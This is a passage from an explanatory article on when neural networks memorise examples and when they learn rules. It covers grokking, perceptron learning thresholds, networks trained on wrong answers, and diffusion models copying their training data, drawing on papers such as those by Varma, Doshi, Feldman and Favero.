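As with modular addition, a table could also ignore the order of the digits. Six digits can form a million ordered windows but only 5,005 unordered ones. With 5 million examples, a per-pointer table of unordered windows would score above 99.99% without doing any addition. On the most favourable reading, then, these runs rule out a table that both treats each pointer separately and keeps the digits in order, but not a table that drops either restriction.

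A small enough training set would rule out more of these tables. With m = 5 and 100,000 examples, a shared window table would score about 19%, although one that also ignored order would still score 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a network that succeeded with so little data. Instead, they withheld certain windows from training altogether, and the networks that trained successfully still got those windows right.

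### Coverage in other tasks

A network trained on nearly every possible input may still fail on the rest. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a two-step task with 50 symbols. A random table turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second random table combines that with the third symbol to give the answer. Because both tables are random, the network has no arithmetic to discover. But if two pairs of symbols give the same answers when followed by the same third symbols, a learner can infer that the pairs are interchangeable and use what it knows about one to answer a question about the other.

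With 5,000 training examples, a learner that accepted a single shared context as evidence that two pairs are interchangeable could in principle answer every test question by such substitutions. But test accuracy jumped to near perfect only at around 20,000 examples. A network trained on 10,000 was more likely to answer a question correctly when more shared contexts supported the answer. The pointer networks may have needed many examples per table entry for a similar reason.

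Chang and colleagues distinguish this kind of substitution from two other ways to generalise. A network may use a general property of a function, such as order not mattering in a sum, or it may reuse one operation in several positions. In the pointer task, ignoring the order of the digits uses a property, and sharing one window table among ten pointers reuses an operation. Overlap of this sort also mattered a great deal in the more recent *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), where networks that answered directly scored 70–100% on new combinations of functions in some settings and close to zero in others, depending on whether those combinations were equivalent to ones in training.

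A table can also produce output that looks original. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on 4,096 black-and-white pictures of 36 pixels each. Each picture is divided into equal groups of pixels, and every group must contain an even number of pixels of one colour. With groups of four, there are only eight valid groups, but each picture contains nine groups, so about 134 million valid pictures are possible. A generator that stored the eight valid groups and combined them at random would follow the rule perfectly and almost never copy a training picture.

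Wang and colleagues found that the networks made new valid pictures mostly by recombining groups that had occurred in training. The training pictures contained nearly all the valid groups of up to 12 pixels, so the networks could hardly produce a new valid group of that size. Longer groups give a better test because many valid ones are missing from the training pictures. For example, there are 131,072 valid groups of 18 pixels, and 4,096 pictures can contain at most 8,192 of them. Generated groups of more than 12 pixels that had not occurred in training followed the rule only about as often as expected by chance. The networks therefore did well only where a table of groups would have been enough.

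## Why does accuracy jump once the training set reaches a certain size?

The *critical training-set size* is the number or share of examples around which test accuracy goes from poor to near perfect. Coverage can't fully explain the jump in the MLP's accuracy on the pointer task, because the MLP was still at chance on four-digit windows when a table would already have been almost complete. Accuracy also jumps on modular addition, where a table would have no entry for any held-out pair.

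### Wrong candidates can run out all at once

Physicists have worked out one such jump in detail for a very simple network called a perceptron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible perceptrons. One of them, the teacher, labels random inputs to produce the training examples. The student can be any perceptron that matches all the labels so far. The question is how many examples it takes to rule out every perceptron except the teacher.

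Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, measures how close a student is to the teacher by their overlap R, the share of weights that match minus the share that don't. A student with 85% of its weights right has R = 0.7. The number of students with overlap R is about exp(N · S(R)), where

S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)]

(Kinzel's printed formula adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which would give 4^N students at R = 1, where there is only the teacher.)

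A student with overlap R disagrees with the teacher on a share arccos(R)/π of random inputs. With α examples per weight, or αN in total, it therefore survives them all with probability

(1 − arccos(R)/π)^(αN)

Multiplying the two gives the expected number of surviving students:

exp(N · [S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)])

The first term in the bracket is positive and the second is negative. Because N multiplies their sum, a small increase in α can reduce the number of survivors from very large to almost zero.

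With N = 1,000, for example, there are about 10^182 students with exactly 850 weights right, and each of them is wrong on 25% of new inputs. After 1,400 examples, about 42,000 of these students should still fit all the data. After 1,500, the expected number is about one hundred-millionth.

Students that are nearly right disappear much earlier. A student with one wrong weight is wrong on about 2% of inputs, because that weight decides the answer whenever the other 999 terms nearly cancel. There are only 1,000 such students, and after 1,000 examples the expected number of survivors is below 0.000002. So a student stays badly wrong, rather than approaching the teacher in small steps, until the large groups of bad students run out at almost the same time. As N grows, students with between 75% and 92.5% of their weights right all vanish between α = 1.37 and α = 1.45.

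Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, made this count precise and found that no wrong student survives beyond α = 1.448. The true threshold is lower because similar students tend to survive together, so a few training sets with many survivors raise the average. The replica method, a physics technique that lacks a full mathematical justification, gives a threshold of α = 1.245. Haussler and colleagues note that this agrees with computer searches through every possible perceptron for N up to 32. The threshold can't be below 1, since there are N unknown weights and each label supplies at most one bit of information.

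These figures apply to a student picked at random from all those that fit the data. Other ways of training have other thresholds. Kinzel describes students trained with so much random noise that they often accept mistakes. Their thresholds depend on α multiplied by a number β, which shrinks as the noise grows. An exact copy of the teacher becomes the most stable outcome once this product passes 1.69. But a poor student remains fairly stable until the product reaches 2.08, so between these values training can get stuck with a poor student.

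### The same learner may jump on one rule and improve gradually on another

Haussler and colleagues also studied rules of the form "answer yes if every input on this list is 1", where the student has to find the list. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs and the true list is empty, so the right answer is always yes. About half the inputs in a random example are 0, and none of those can be on the list because the answer is still yes. Each example therefore rules out about half of the remaining inputs. After five examples about 32 are left, and a student that lists all of them will wrongly answer no to almost everything. After ten examples about one is left, and after fifteen there are probably none. Between five and fifteen examples, the worst student that still fits the data goes from almost always wrong to probably always right.

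Now suppose the right answer is always no. A student with ten inputs on its list answers yes to only one random example in 1,024, so it takes many examples to rule it out. A great many students have long lists, so the bound on the error now falls gradually, although the set of candidate rules is the same as before.

A network can also fit every example while learning nothing about the rule. *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* analyses networks made of K perceptrons, each with its own inputs and with weights that can take any value. In a parity machine, the answer depends on whether an odd number of the K perceptrons output −1. Again a student learns from a teacher of the same design. Up to about log₂ K examples per weight, a typical student that fits all the labels has no overlap with the teacher and gets half of all new questions wrong. Beyond that point, the error drops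 and then shrinks roughly as 0.62/α, where α is the number of examples per weight. The result is exact only for large K, but for K = 16 the formula gives a threshold of four examples per weight.

The parity machine can also store random labels for up to log₂ K examples per weight. Below that limit, every set of labels is equally likely to come from a teacher, so the student can't learn anything about new questions from the teacher's labels. A committee machine instead takes a majority vote of the K perceptrons. Only a small fraction of all possible sets of labels is likely to come from a committee, and the committee's error falls smoothly as the training set grows past the committee's limit for storing random labels.

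A perceptron with weights of ±1 reaches its limit for memorising random labels before the training set is large enough for accuracy to jump. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as 0.83 examples per weight, so a perceptron with 1,000 weights would be very unlikely to fit 1,000 randomly labelled examples perfectly. If a teacher perceptron supplied the labels, a student could fit all 1,000, but its weights would probably still differ from the teacher's.

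### Learned features can need fewer examples than fixed similarity

The jump in accuracy on modular addition must come from more data changing which complete table of answers the network learns. The data can't rule out every wrong table while any answers are missing, because every way of filling them in fits the training examples, and a large enough network can store any of the resulting tables.

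Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the jump in accuracy to a change in how the network works during training. At first, the weights are close to their random starting values, and the effects of small adjustments to them add up. At this stage the network answers by comparing each input with its training examples, like a kernel method, and the starting weights determine which inputs count as similar. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can fit its whole training set this way.

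Doing well on the remaining questions is harder. The proof that a kernel method needs a constant share of all p² pairs relies on an untrained network having no information about which symbol stands for which number. If the symbols were shuffled, the new addition table would be exactly as hard to learn as the original, so a kernel method must do equally well, on average, on every shuffled version. But with n training examples it can only produce mixtures of n patterns, which its similarity measure fixes without regard to the answers. There are too many shuffled tables for a small set of patterns to approximate them all.

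This lower bound concerns squared error, which measures how far the network's scores for the possible answers are from their targets. A network with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that a similar bound holds for accuracy but haven't proved it. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the constant share, so it can't predict a threshold for p = 97.

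As training continues, the weights move far enough to change what the network treats as similar. Researchers call this feature learning. For a two-layer network at this stage, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about

p^(5/3)

pairs are enough, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The network has to fit all its training data, and the right answer's score has to beat the others by close to the widest margin possible for the size of the network's largest weight. Relatively few functions can achieve such a clear margin with small weights. Once the training set is large enough, a function from this restricted set is unlikely to fit it by accident and still be wrong elsewhere.

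The table has p² pairs, so p^(5/3) pairs make up 1/p^(1/3) of it. This share halves when p becomes eight times as large. For p = 97, the formula gives about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so only the trend is meaningful.

Mohamadi and colleagues also prove a cleaner version of the comparison, for a network that is given two numbers and a proposed answer and determines whether the answer is right. There are p³ possible questions, and both bounds use squared error. A kernel method again needs a constant fraction of all the questions, while a network with small weights needs only about p², or roughly 1/p of the total.

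The experiments fit this account fairly well. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the network's similarity measure hardly changed until the network had fitted its training examples, and then changed a great deal. The same happened in a one-layer transformer. When they started a two-layer network from smaller weights, which have to grow a lot before the network can fit anything, the delay between good training accuracy and good test accuracy shrank and eventually disappeared, although training took longer overall.

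The theorem for p^(5/3) doesn't predict a sudden jump. Its bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find a network that meets its conditions, although the experiments suggest it can.

### Storing examples costs more as they accumulate

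Test accuracy can also jump during training, while the training set stays the same. Power and colleagues discovered this in their small networks and named it *grokking*. A network would fit all its training examples early on but do badly on the test set, then reach near-perfect test accuracy much later. This delay grew faster than exponentially as the training set shrank.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, connect this delay to the size of the training set. Their networks learn by minimising

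average error on the training set + (c/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term is a penalty known as weight decay, and c sets its strength. The network gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Raising the right answer's score reduces the first term, but this usually takes larger weights, which increase the second. Training therefore favours mechanisms that produce high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such mechanisms efficient.

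Suppose one part of a network stores examples and another part computes the rule. The storing part needs more weight for every example added to the training set, while the computing part already handles the new examples. Storing needs less weight when there are very few examples, but the rule needs less once the training set passes a critical size. The delay in grokking arises because the network learns the rule more slowly than it stores examples, even when the rule needs less weight in the end.

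Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113, which makes 12,769 pairs. They trained some networks on random labels, which the networks could only store. They compared these with networks that were trained on large training sets and got more than 95% of their scores, by size, from a mechanism that earlier researchers had identified as the general solution. To produce the same score, the storing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the others needed about the same. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient storing networks were more efficient than some of the networks that had learned the rule, so the crossover must differ from run to run.

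The account also led Varma and colleagues to two predictions. The more striking is that a network should lose the rule if someone removes enough of its training data. They trained networks to 100% accuracy on the whole table, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training examples stayed at 100%. They call this *ungrokking*. The drop came at the same training-set size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing c scales the penalty on both mechanisms by the same factor. They also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and symbol-manipulation tasks.

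Ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when it is trained further on a smaller set, would be hard to explain if larger training sets helped only by ruling out wrong candidates. The correct table fits the smaller set perfectly and the network already has it, so nothing in the data forces a change. The penalty on large weights does force one if memorising the remaining examples takes smaller weights than keeping the rule.

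Varma and colleagues also predicted, more tentatively, that near the crossover the two mechanisms might end up about equally strong, leaving test accuracy somewhere in the middle. To look for this *semi-grokking*, they trained 200 networks from random starting weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy, and one example reached 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the training data before reaching 100%.

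In one hand-picked run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. A lookup table of the training pairs that ignored the order of the two numbers would score only about 12% on the held-out pairs, so the network must have learned something more general even when its accuracy was 55%.

The starting point also affects how much data a network needs. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs. Some networks that had first trained on the whole table stayed at about 70% when they were then trained on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Because they had already seen every pair, this doesn't show that a network could learn the rule from so few. It does show that a training set can be too small for a network to find a solution but large enough for it to keep one it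 already has. Varma and colleagues themselves conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

Their explanation depends on weight decay, but grokking sometimes occurs without it, only more slowly. They suggest that ordinary training has some other built-in tendency towards small weights. This is plausible, but it means the experiments with weight decay don't explain every case.

Varma and colleagues' explanation is compatible with that of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose theorem also assumes a limit on the size of the weights. Mohamadi and colleagues explain why a network can't generalise until it has changed its features, while Varma and colleagues explain why it would keep changing after it has fitted the training data.

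### Is the threshold a fixed share of the table?

If the critical size grows like p^(5/3), larger tables should need a smaller share of their pairs. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no such decline. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition for 13 primes and ten training shares, with 50 runs for each combination (6,500 in total). The 50 runs in each combination used the same training pairs and differed only in their random seeds.

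Bi and colleagues measured the network's internal responses to held-out questions rather than its test accuracy. Each response is a list of 128 numbers. The researchers compared how much the responses varied along their five strongest directions with how much they varied along all the others. A high ratio means that a few patterns account for most of the variation, which earlier work links to the general solution. The larger p was, the narrower the range of training shares over which the ratio rose from low to high.

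To find out whether the different primes share a threshold, they borrowed a test from the physics of magnets. For each prime, they calculated

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) / (3 × (average of m²)²)

where m is the logarithm of that ratio and the averages run over the 50 runs. If there is a real transition at a common point, the curves of U for different primes should cross there. They crossed at about 39% of pairs, without a significant drift as p grew. A second sweep with six primes between 149 and 397 and more closely spaced training shares put the crossing at 41.8%, and the crossings were closer together.

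Bi and colleagues then looked at how much m varied between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing with p near a true transition, but level off in a smooth crossover. They fitted a formula for each case and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit. The formula with a growing peak did better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. A difference of ten points usually counts as strong evidence.

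This is good evidence against the particular smooth crossover they tested. However, their formula for levelling off can only bend downwards, so it would fit badly if the peak grew faster and faster before levelling off at some larger p. They also couldn't tell whether the transition is a true jump or a continuous change. The two largest primes showed one sign of a jump, but the 50 runs didn't form the two separate groups one would expect if some had jumped and others hadn't.

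At first sight, the constant share conflicts with p^(5/3). A threshold that follows this formula should fall by 28% between p = 149 and p = 397, for instance from 42% of pairs to 30%. The second sweep covered only shares between 36% and 46%, so a threshold of 30% would have been outside its range, but the curves crossed near the middle of that range.

But the theorem and the experiment differ in both network size and training. Mohamadi and colleagues assume that the network's width grows with p and is at least 8p units. Bi and colleagues kept the network the same size throughout, and they warn that its capacity could become a limitation for much larger p. The theorem also assumes that training has reached a solution with a near-maximal margin, while Bi and colleagues stopped every run after 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. With 40% of pairs in training, that is about 2,300 passes through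 the data at p = 149 but only about 325 at p = 397. Larger tables may need a smaller share of pairs but more training, and these two effects could roughly cancel out.

Other results make it likely that training time matters. The table below compares four results for transformers on modular addition.

| Training | p | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 steps (Bi and colleagues) | up to 397 | 39–42% | shared threshold in internal responses |
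| From random weights (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan) | 113 | 20% | at least 99.9% of held-out pairs right in all ten runs |
| From random weights, about 18 million steps (Varma and colleagues) | 113 | 12% | 100% test accuracy in one hand-picked run |
| After training on the whole table (Varma and colleagues) | 113 | 6–8% | about 70% test accuracy in some runs |

The run at 12% took about 450 times as many steps as Bi and colleagues allowed. Because the number of steps needed rises so steeply as the training set shrinks, any fixed limit on steps will produce a fairly sharp cut-off in how much data the network needs. The 39–42% threshold may therefore be the smallest share of the data from which this network can learn within 40,000 steps. Repeating the sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the threshold moves.

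### Jumps that don't require a rule

Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can jump even if the network improves gradually. In the ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues estimated how much the general mechanism and the stored examples each contributed to the right answer's score. As the training set grew, the ratio between the two rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude. But the network gives whichever answer has the highest score, so accuracy changes quickly where the two mechanisms are about equally strong and hardly changes elsewhere.

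The effect is stronger when an answer has several parts and all of them must be right. Suppose a network has to give ten digits and has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 80% to 95% and then to 99%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 11% to 60% and then to 90%. Scoring the digits separately would show a much more gradual improvement.

Accuracy can also jump when a network is only filling in a look-up table, especially on a chart where each step along the axis multiplies the training set by ten. A training set with a tenth as many random examples as the table has entries covers about 10% of those entries. With equal numbers it covers 63%, and with ten times as many examples it covers 99.995%. The rise is steeper if each question requires ten separate look-ups. The share of questions whose entries are all covered then goes from 1%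 with an average of one example per entry to 60% with three and 93% with five.

Grokking also does not by itself show that a network has switched from looking up answers to applying a rule. To check their explanation, Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which both mechanisms were look-up tables, one with the right answers to all questions and the other with the right answers to only the training questions. When they made the complete table more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation produced the usual delayed drop in test error. When they made both tables equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared. When they made the complete table less efficient, it never took over. Their explanation requires an efficient solution that also works on new questions, but that solution need not be the rule.

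The size of the jump doesn't show whether the network has learned the rule either. The parity machine's error drops suddenly at its threshold, but the machine still makes mistakes afterwards and improves only gradually. A learner can also approach a rule without any jump, as with the list whose right answer is always no. A jump is evidence of a different kind of solution only if the change is too sharp for the scoring method or growing coverage to explain.

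On modular addition, the jump can't be explained by a larger training set covering more of the possible pairs, because even a lookup table that treats a + b and b + a as the same pair improves only gradually as the set grows. So a network that reaches 100% accuracy after training on 12% of the pairs must have found some regularity that extends well beyond its examples. In the pointer task, the same evidence would require testing the network on windows that never occurred in training.

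## Can one network both memorise and learn the rule?

An experimenter can test one network for both memorisation and rule learning by putting wrong answers into its training set. A network that has learned addition modulo 97 will answer 13 when asked for 50 + 60. If the training set wrongly gives the answer as 71, the network can reproduce that only by storing it. The number of wrong answers it reproduces shows how much it has stored, and its score on held-out questions shows whether it can also add.

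### Training on wrong answers

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network of 500 hidden units on half of the table. They first replaced 35% of the training answers, about 1,650, with random ones, nearly all of them wrong. The network learned to reproduce close to 100% of the training answers, including the wrong ones. It also gave the true sum for close to 100% of the held-out questions.

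A table of memorised training answers can't explain the score on held-out questions. Even a table that ignores the order of the two numbers would score only about 33% here, because some of the training answers are wrong. It would score about 50% if they were all correct.

Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay, the penalty on large weights. When it was strong enough, the network still answered the held-out questions correctly, but its training accuracy levelled off at about 65% because it gave the true sums for the questions whose training answers were wrong. With weaker weight decay, it corrected some of the wrong answers and memorised the rest.

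| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% random answers, no weight decay | near 100% | near 100% | the rule and the wrong answers |
| 35% random answers, strong weight decay | about 65% | near 100% | the rule only |
| Very few examples or very many random answers | near 100% | about 1% (guessing) | the training answers only |

A network that has memorised all the wrong answers it was trained on may or may not be able to add, so evidence of memorisation doesn't show that a network lacks the rule. A perfect test score also doesn't rule out memorisation, because a network can get one whether it has memorised all of the wrong answers or none.

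Doshi and colleagues could also tell the two abilities apart inside the network. Units that help with addition have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. To find them, the researchers split each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies, with amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on, and calculated

(sum of a⁴) / (sum of a²)²

A unit's score is high if one wave dominates, and falls to 1/97 if all the waves contribute equally. In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong answers, the units split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When the researchers removed units one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, the network stopped giving the wrong answers but could still add. When they started with the highest scores, it lost the ability to add but still gave the wrong answers it had learned.

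Weight decay removed nearly all the low-scoring units. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, left them in place but reduced their output. A network may therefore still contain units that memorise examples even when its answers show no sign of them.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Some things that a network should learn don't follow from any rule, such as the capital of France or the past tense of "go". Farné and colleagues built their Rules-and-Facts model to study networks that have to learn both. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. A fixed list of weights w, the teacher, gives the rule: the label is +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Each training example gets the teacher's label with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it gets the result of a coin flip, which is a "fact". The learner isn't told which labels are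 which. Farné and colleagues score it on both:

- The *memorisation error* is the share of coin-flip labels in the training set that the trained network gets wrong.
- The *generalisation error* is the probability that the network disagrees with the teacher on a new input.

Guessing gives a generalisation error and a memorisation error of 50% each. An exact copy of the teacher has a generalisation error of zero but a memorisation error of 50%, because random labels agree with the teacher half the time. The training data are the same as in the standard model of noisy labels, with a share ε/2 of the labels wrong. The only difference is that reproducing the wrong labels now counts as a success.

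A perceptron, which has one weight per input number, can't do well on both. Farné and colleagues show that richer models can, and their explanation is easiest to follow for kernel methods, which answer by weighted similarity to the training examples. In their theory, any of the kernels they consider behaves like

K(ρ) = μ₁² ρ + μ₂² ρ²

where ρ measures how well two inputs line up. (They write μ⋆ for μ₂.) For two different random inputs, ρ is typically about 1/√d. With d = 10,000 that is 0.01, and ρ² is only 0.0001. When an input is compared with itself, ρ = 1 and both terms count. The first term therefore carries what the model learns over to new inputs. The second has almost no effect except at the training example itself, so it can store an exception there without disturbing the answers elsewhere. This is the model's spare capacity, and a perceptron has none of it (μ₂ = 0).

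Regularisation, here a penalty of strength λ on large weights, affects how the model uses that capacity. A stronger penalty always makes it forget more facts, but up to a point it can also reduce the damage that the coin flips do to the rule. For models trained on squared error, the best setting for the rule is

λ = μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ₂²

or as close to zero as possible if this is negative. When the formula gives exactly zero, the model recalls every fact and also has the lowest generalisation error that any of these kernels can reach. With 10% facts, this happens when μ₁ is about 1.03 times μ₂. If μ₁ is larger, the model has to forget some facts to do its best on the rule. If it is smaller, the model remembers all the facts but never does quite as well on the rule.

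With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input number, this lowest error is 20.8%. No method could get below 20.1%. More data reduces the error, and for large training sets, how fast it falls hardly depends on whether the model stores the facts. But these models need four times as much data to halve their error, while the best possible method needs only twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether some network could match that faster rate and still store the facts.

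They also tried this with real pictures from CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, while each automobile had a random label. The training set had 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 automobiles, and the test used 2,000 new cats and dogs. They trained networks with about 2.74 million weights, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with many strengths of regularisation. With a two-layer network whose earlier layers had kept their random starting weights, the regularisation strength that worked best on new cats and dogs left a substantial share of the automobile labels wrong. With a trained four-layer network, the best strength still gave the right labels for all 1,228 automobiles.

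This task is easier in one respect than modular addition with wrong answers, because the network can separate the facts from the rule by whether the picture shows an automobile. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, nothing in a question indicates that its training answer is wrong.

### When rare cases make memorising necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on natural data a learner often has to memorise to get the best possible test score. Suppose a set of n bird photographs contains just one kiwi seen from behind. If such pictures make up about one in n of all bird photographs, more will turn up and remembering the label will help. If the picture is a rarity that will almost never recur, remembering it is useless. The learner can't tell which is true from a single example, so it does best to memorise all such examples, including the useless ones.

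To put a number on this, let f be the frequency of a kind of picture. The chance that a kind occurs exactly once among n examples is proportional to f(1 − f)^(n−1). The expected frequency of a kind that has occurred once is therefore

τ = E[f² (1 − f)^(n−1)] / E[f (1 − f)^(n−1)]

where E is the average over kinds. Every one-off example that the learner fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Here τ is about 0.47/n, and 17% of the examples are one-offs. A learner that only guesses their labels among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong, which costs it 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this case is about 15%.

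The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the label of a rare kind from the other examples. That is plausible for photographs but false for modular addition, where a network that has learned the rule can answer questions it has never seen. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that memorising can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

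Feldman measures how far a network has memorised example i by

P(right on i, if i was in training) − P(right on i, if it was not)

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorisation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. For each picture, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. Leaving out one picture at a time would have taken millions of training runs. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, somewhat more than the 2.6 points lost by removing the same number at random.

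Their better evidence comes from pairing individual training and test pictures. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they looked for memorised training pictures that each raised accuracy on some test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of the 888 were paired with only one training picture. When they removed the training pictures in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 pictures account for nearly all of that drop.

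Some of this benefit comes from overlap between the training and test sets. Feldman and Zhang report that the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar-looking subjects from different sets of photographs. The networks had memorised 18,099 training pictures by the same standard, and at most 1,015 of them belonged to a pair. This fits Feldman's claim that a learner has to memorise many useless examples in order to memorise the useful ones, although the count would also miss benefits too small to pass the threshold.

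### Networks made only of look-up tables

The memorised pictures in these pairs help because the network treats a similar new picture in the same way. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, asked how well a system could perform if it could only memorise. He built networks entirely from small look-up tables. Each table reads k bits, counts how often each pattern of those bits occurred with the answer 0 and with the answer 1, and outputs the more common answer. The tables in the first layer read random pixels, and those in later layers read the outputs of random tables in the layer before. The networks learn only by counting, without gradually adjusting weights.

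The task was to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9 in black-and-white pictures of 784 pixels. A single table for whole pictures would need 2^784 rows, and almost no test picture would match a filled-in row. Chatterjee's network had five layers of 1,024 tables and a final table for the answer. He trained it on 60,000 pictures and also tried training it with random labels.

| Bits per table (k) | Rows per table | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy on random labels |
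|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

At k = 12, the network of tables could fit most of a randomly labelled training set, and it still got 90% of new pictures right when trained on the true labels. Doing both is therefore not evidence that an ordinary neural network does more than store patterns. But the tables did much worse on this task than an ordinary image network, which scored 98%, or copying the answer of the nearest training picture, which scored 97%. On a similar two-way task with CIFAR-10 pictures, the tables scored 63%, the same as copying the nearest picture's answer, while the image network scored 71%.

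Whether a network with small tables memorises at all is debatable. At k = 8, each row of a table summarises 234 pictures on average, so removing one picture rarely changes anything. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. By that measure, Chatterjee's network had an average score of about 0.02 at k = 8 and about 0.34 at k = 16. A network that solved the pointer task with a complete table would also score about zero, because each entry occurs many times in training. Detecting that kind of table requires removing every example of an entry at once.

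### Learning the rules first and copying later

In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it can answer new questions. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the opposite order in diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples, then produces new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If it fitted its training task perfectly, it could produce only exact copies of the training examples.

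One of their experiments used strings of eight symbols from a made-up grammar. The grammar starts with one of 16 symbols and replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols, three times in a row. Each symbol has four permitted pairs, which the researchers drew at random and kept fixed. This allows 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 valid strings, or one in 16,384 of all possible strings of that length. Earlier theory predicts that a model needs roughly 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 examples to learn all the rules.

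With 16,384 training strings, more than 85% of the model's strings were valid before it started copying training strings. With 256, the model produced valid strings only when it was copying training strings. Anyone who looked only at the share of valid strings might have concluded that the second model had eventually learned the grammar too.

A model trained on a harder, five-level grammar, with too few examples to learn all of it, learned the rules for neighbouring symbols but never the deepest ones. The strings it generated followed the deepest rules only after it started copying its training examples. A model can therefore learn part of a rule and make up for the rest by memorising examples.

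Copying began after a number of training steps proportional to the size of the training set, while the number of steps needed to learn the grammar did not depend on that size. Favero and colleagues explain this with a calculation for kernel methods. Each example makes up 1/P of a training set of size P, so the pull towards its exact details is 1/P as strong and takes about P times as long to have an effect. In small networks, copying began after about the same number of steps whether each step used a few examples or all of them, so its start depended on the number of steps rather than on how often the network had seen each example.

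The same pattern appeared with text and photographs. In one test, Favero and colleagues trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity faces with no pictures in common, then had both generate images from the same noise. Before the models began copying their training pictures, they produced nearly identical faces. The resemblance must have come from what the two sets shared, or from the models' common design.

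The difference from grokking probably arises because different solutions fit the training data perfectly. In modular addition with correct answers, the rule fits perfectly, but a diffusion model can fit its training data perfectly only by copying it. Training therefore keeps pushing the diffusion model towards copies after it has learned the rules. Stopping early preserves those rules, whereas in grokking it can leave a network that has only memorised.

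Larger models may leave less time to stop training after they learn the rules but before they start copying their training examples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), which uses the same kind of grammar, found that this period became shorter as models grew, up to a certain size.

Copies don't always come to make up most of a model's output, at least within a normal training run. In the experiments with CIFAR-10 pictures, each model had about half a billion weights and trained for 262,144 steps. By the end, the models with small training sets produced only copies. The model trained on 16,384 pictures copied about 1% of its output, so finding one of those copies would be poor evidence about how it produced the other 99%.

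## What do tests on deliberately withheld cases show?

Testing a network on withheld cases can show whether it relies on a look-up table, because a network that does can only guess when the entry it needs never occurred in training. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tests on the pointer task, in which one part of the input determines which other part to read, and got opposite results.

### Digits missing from certain positions

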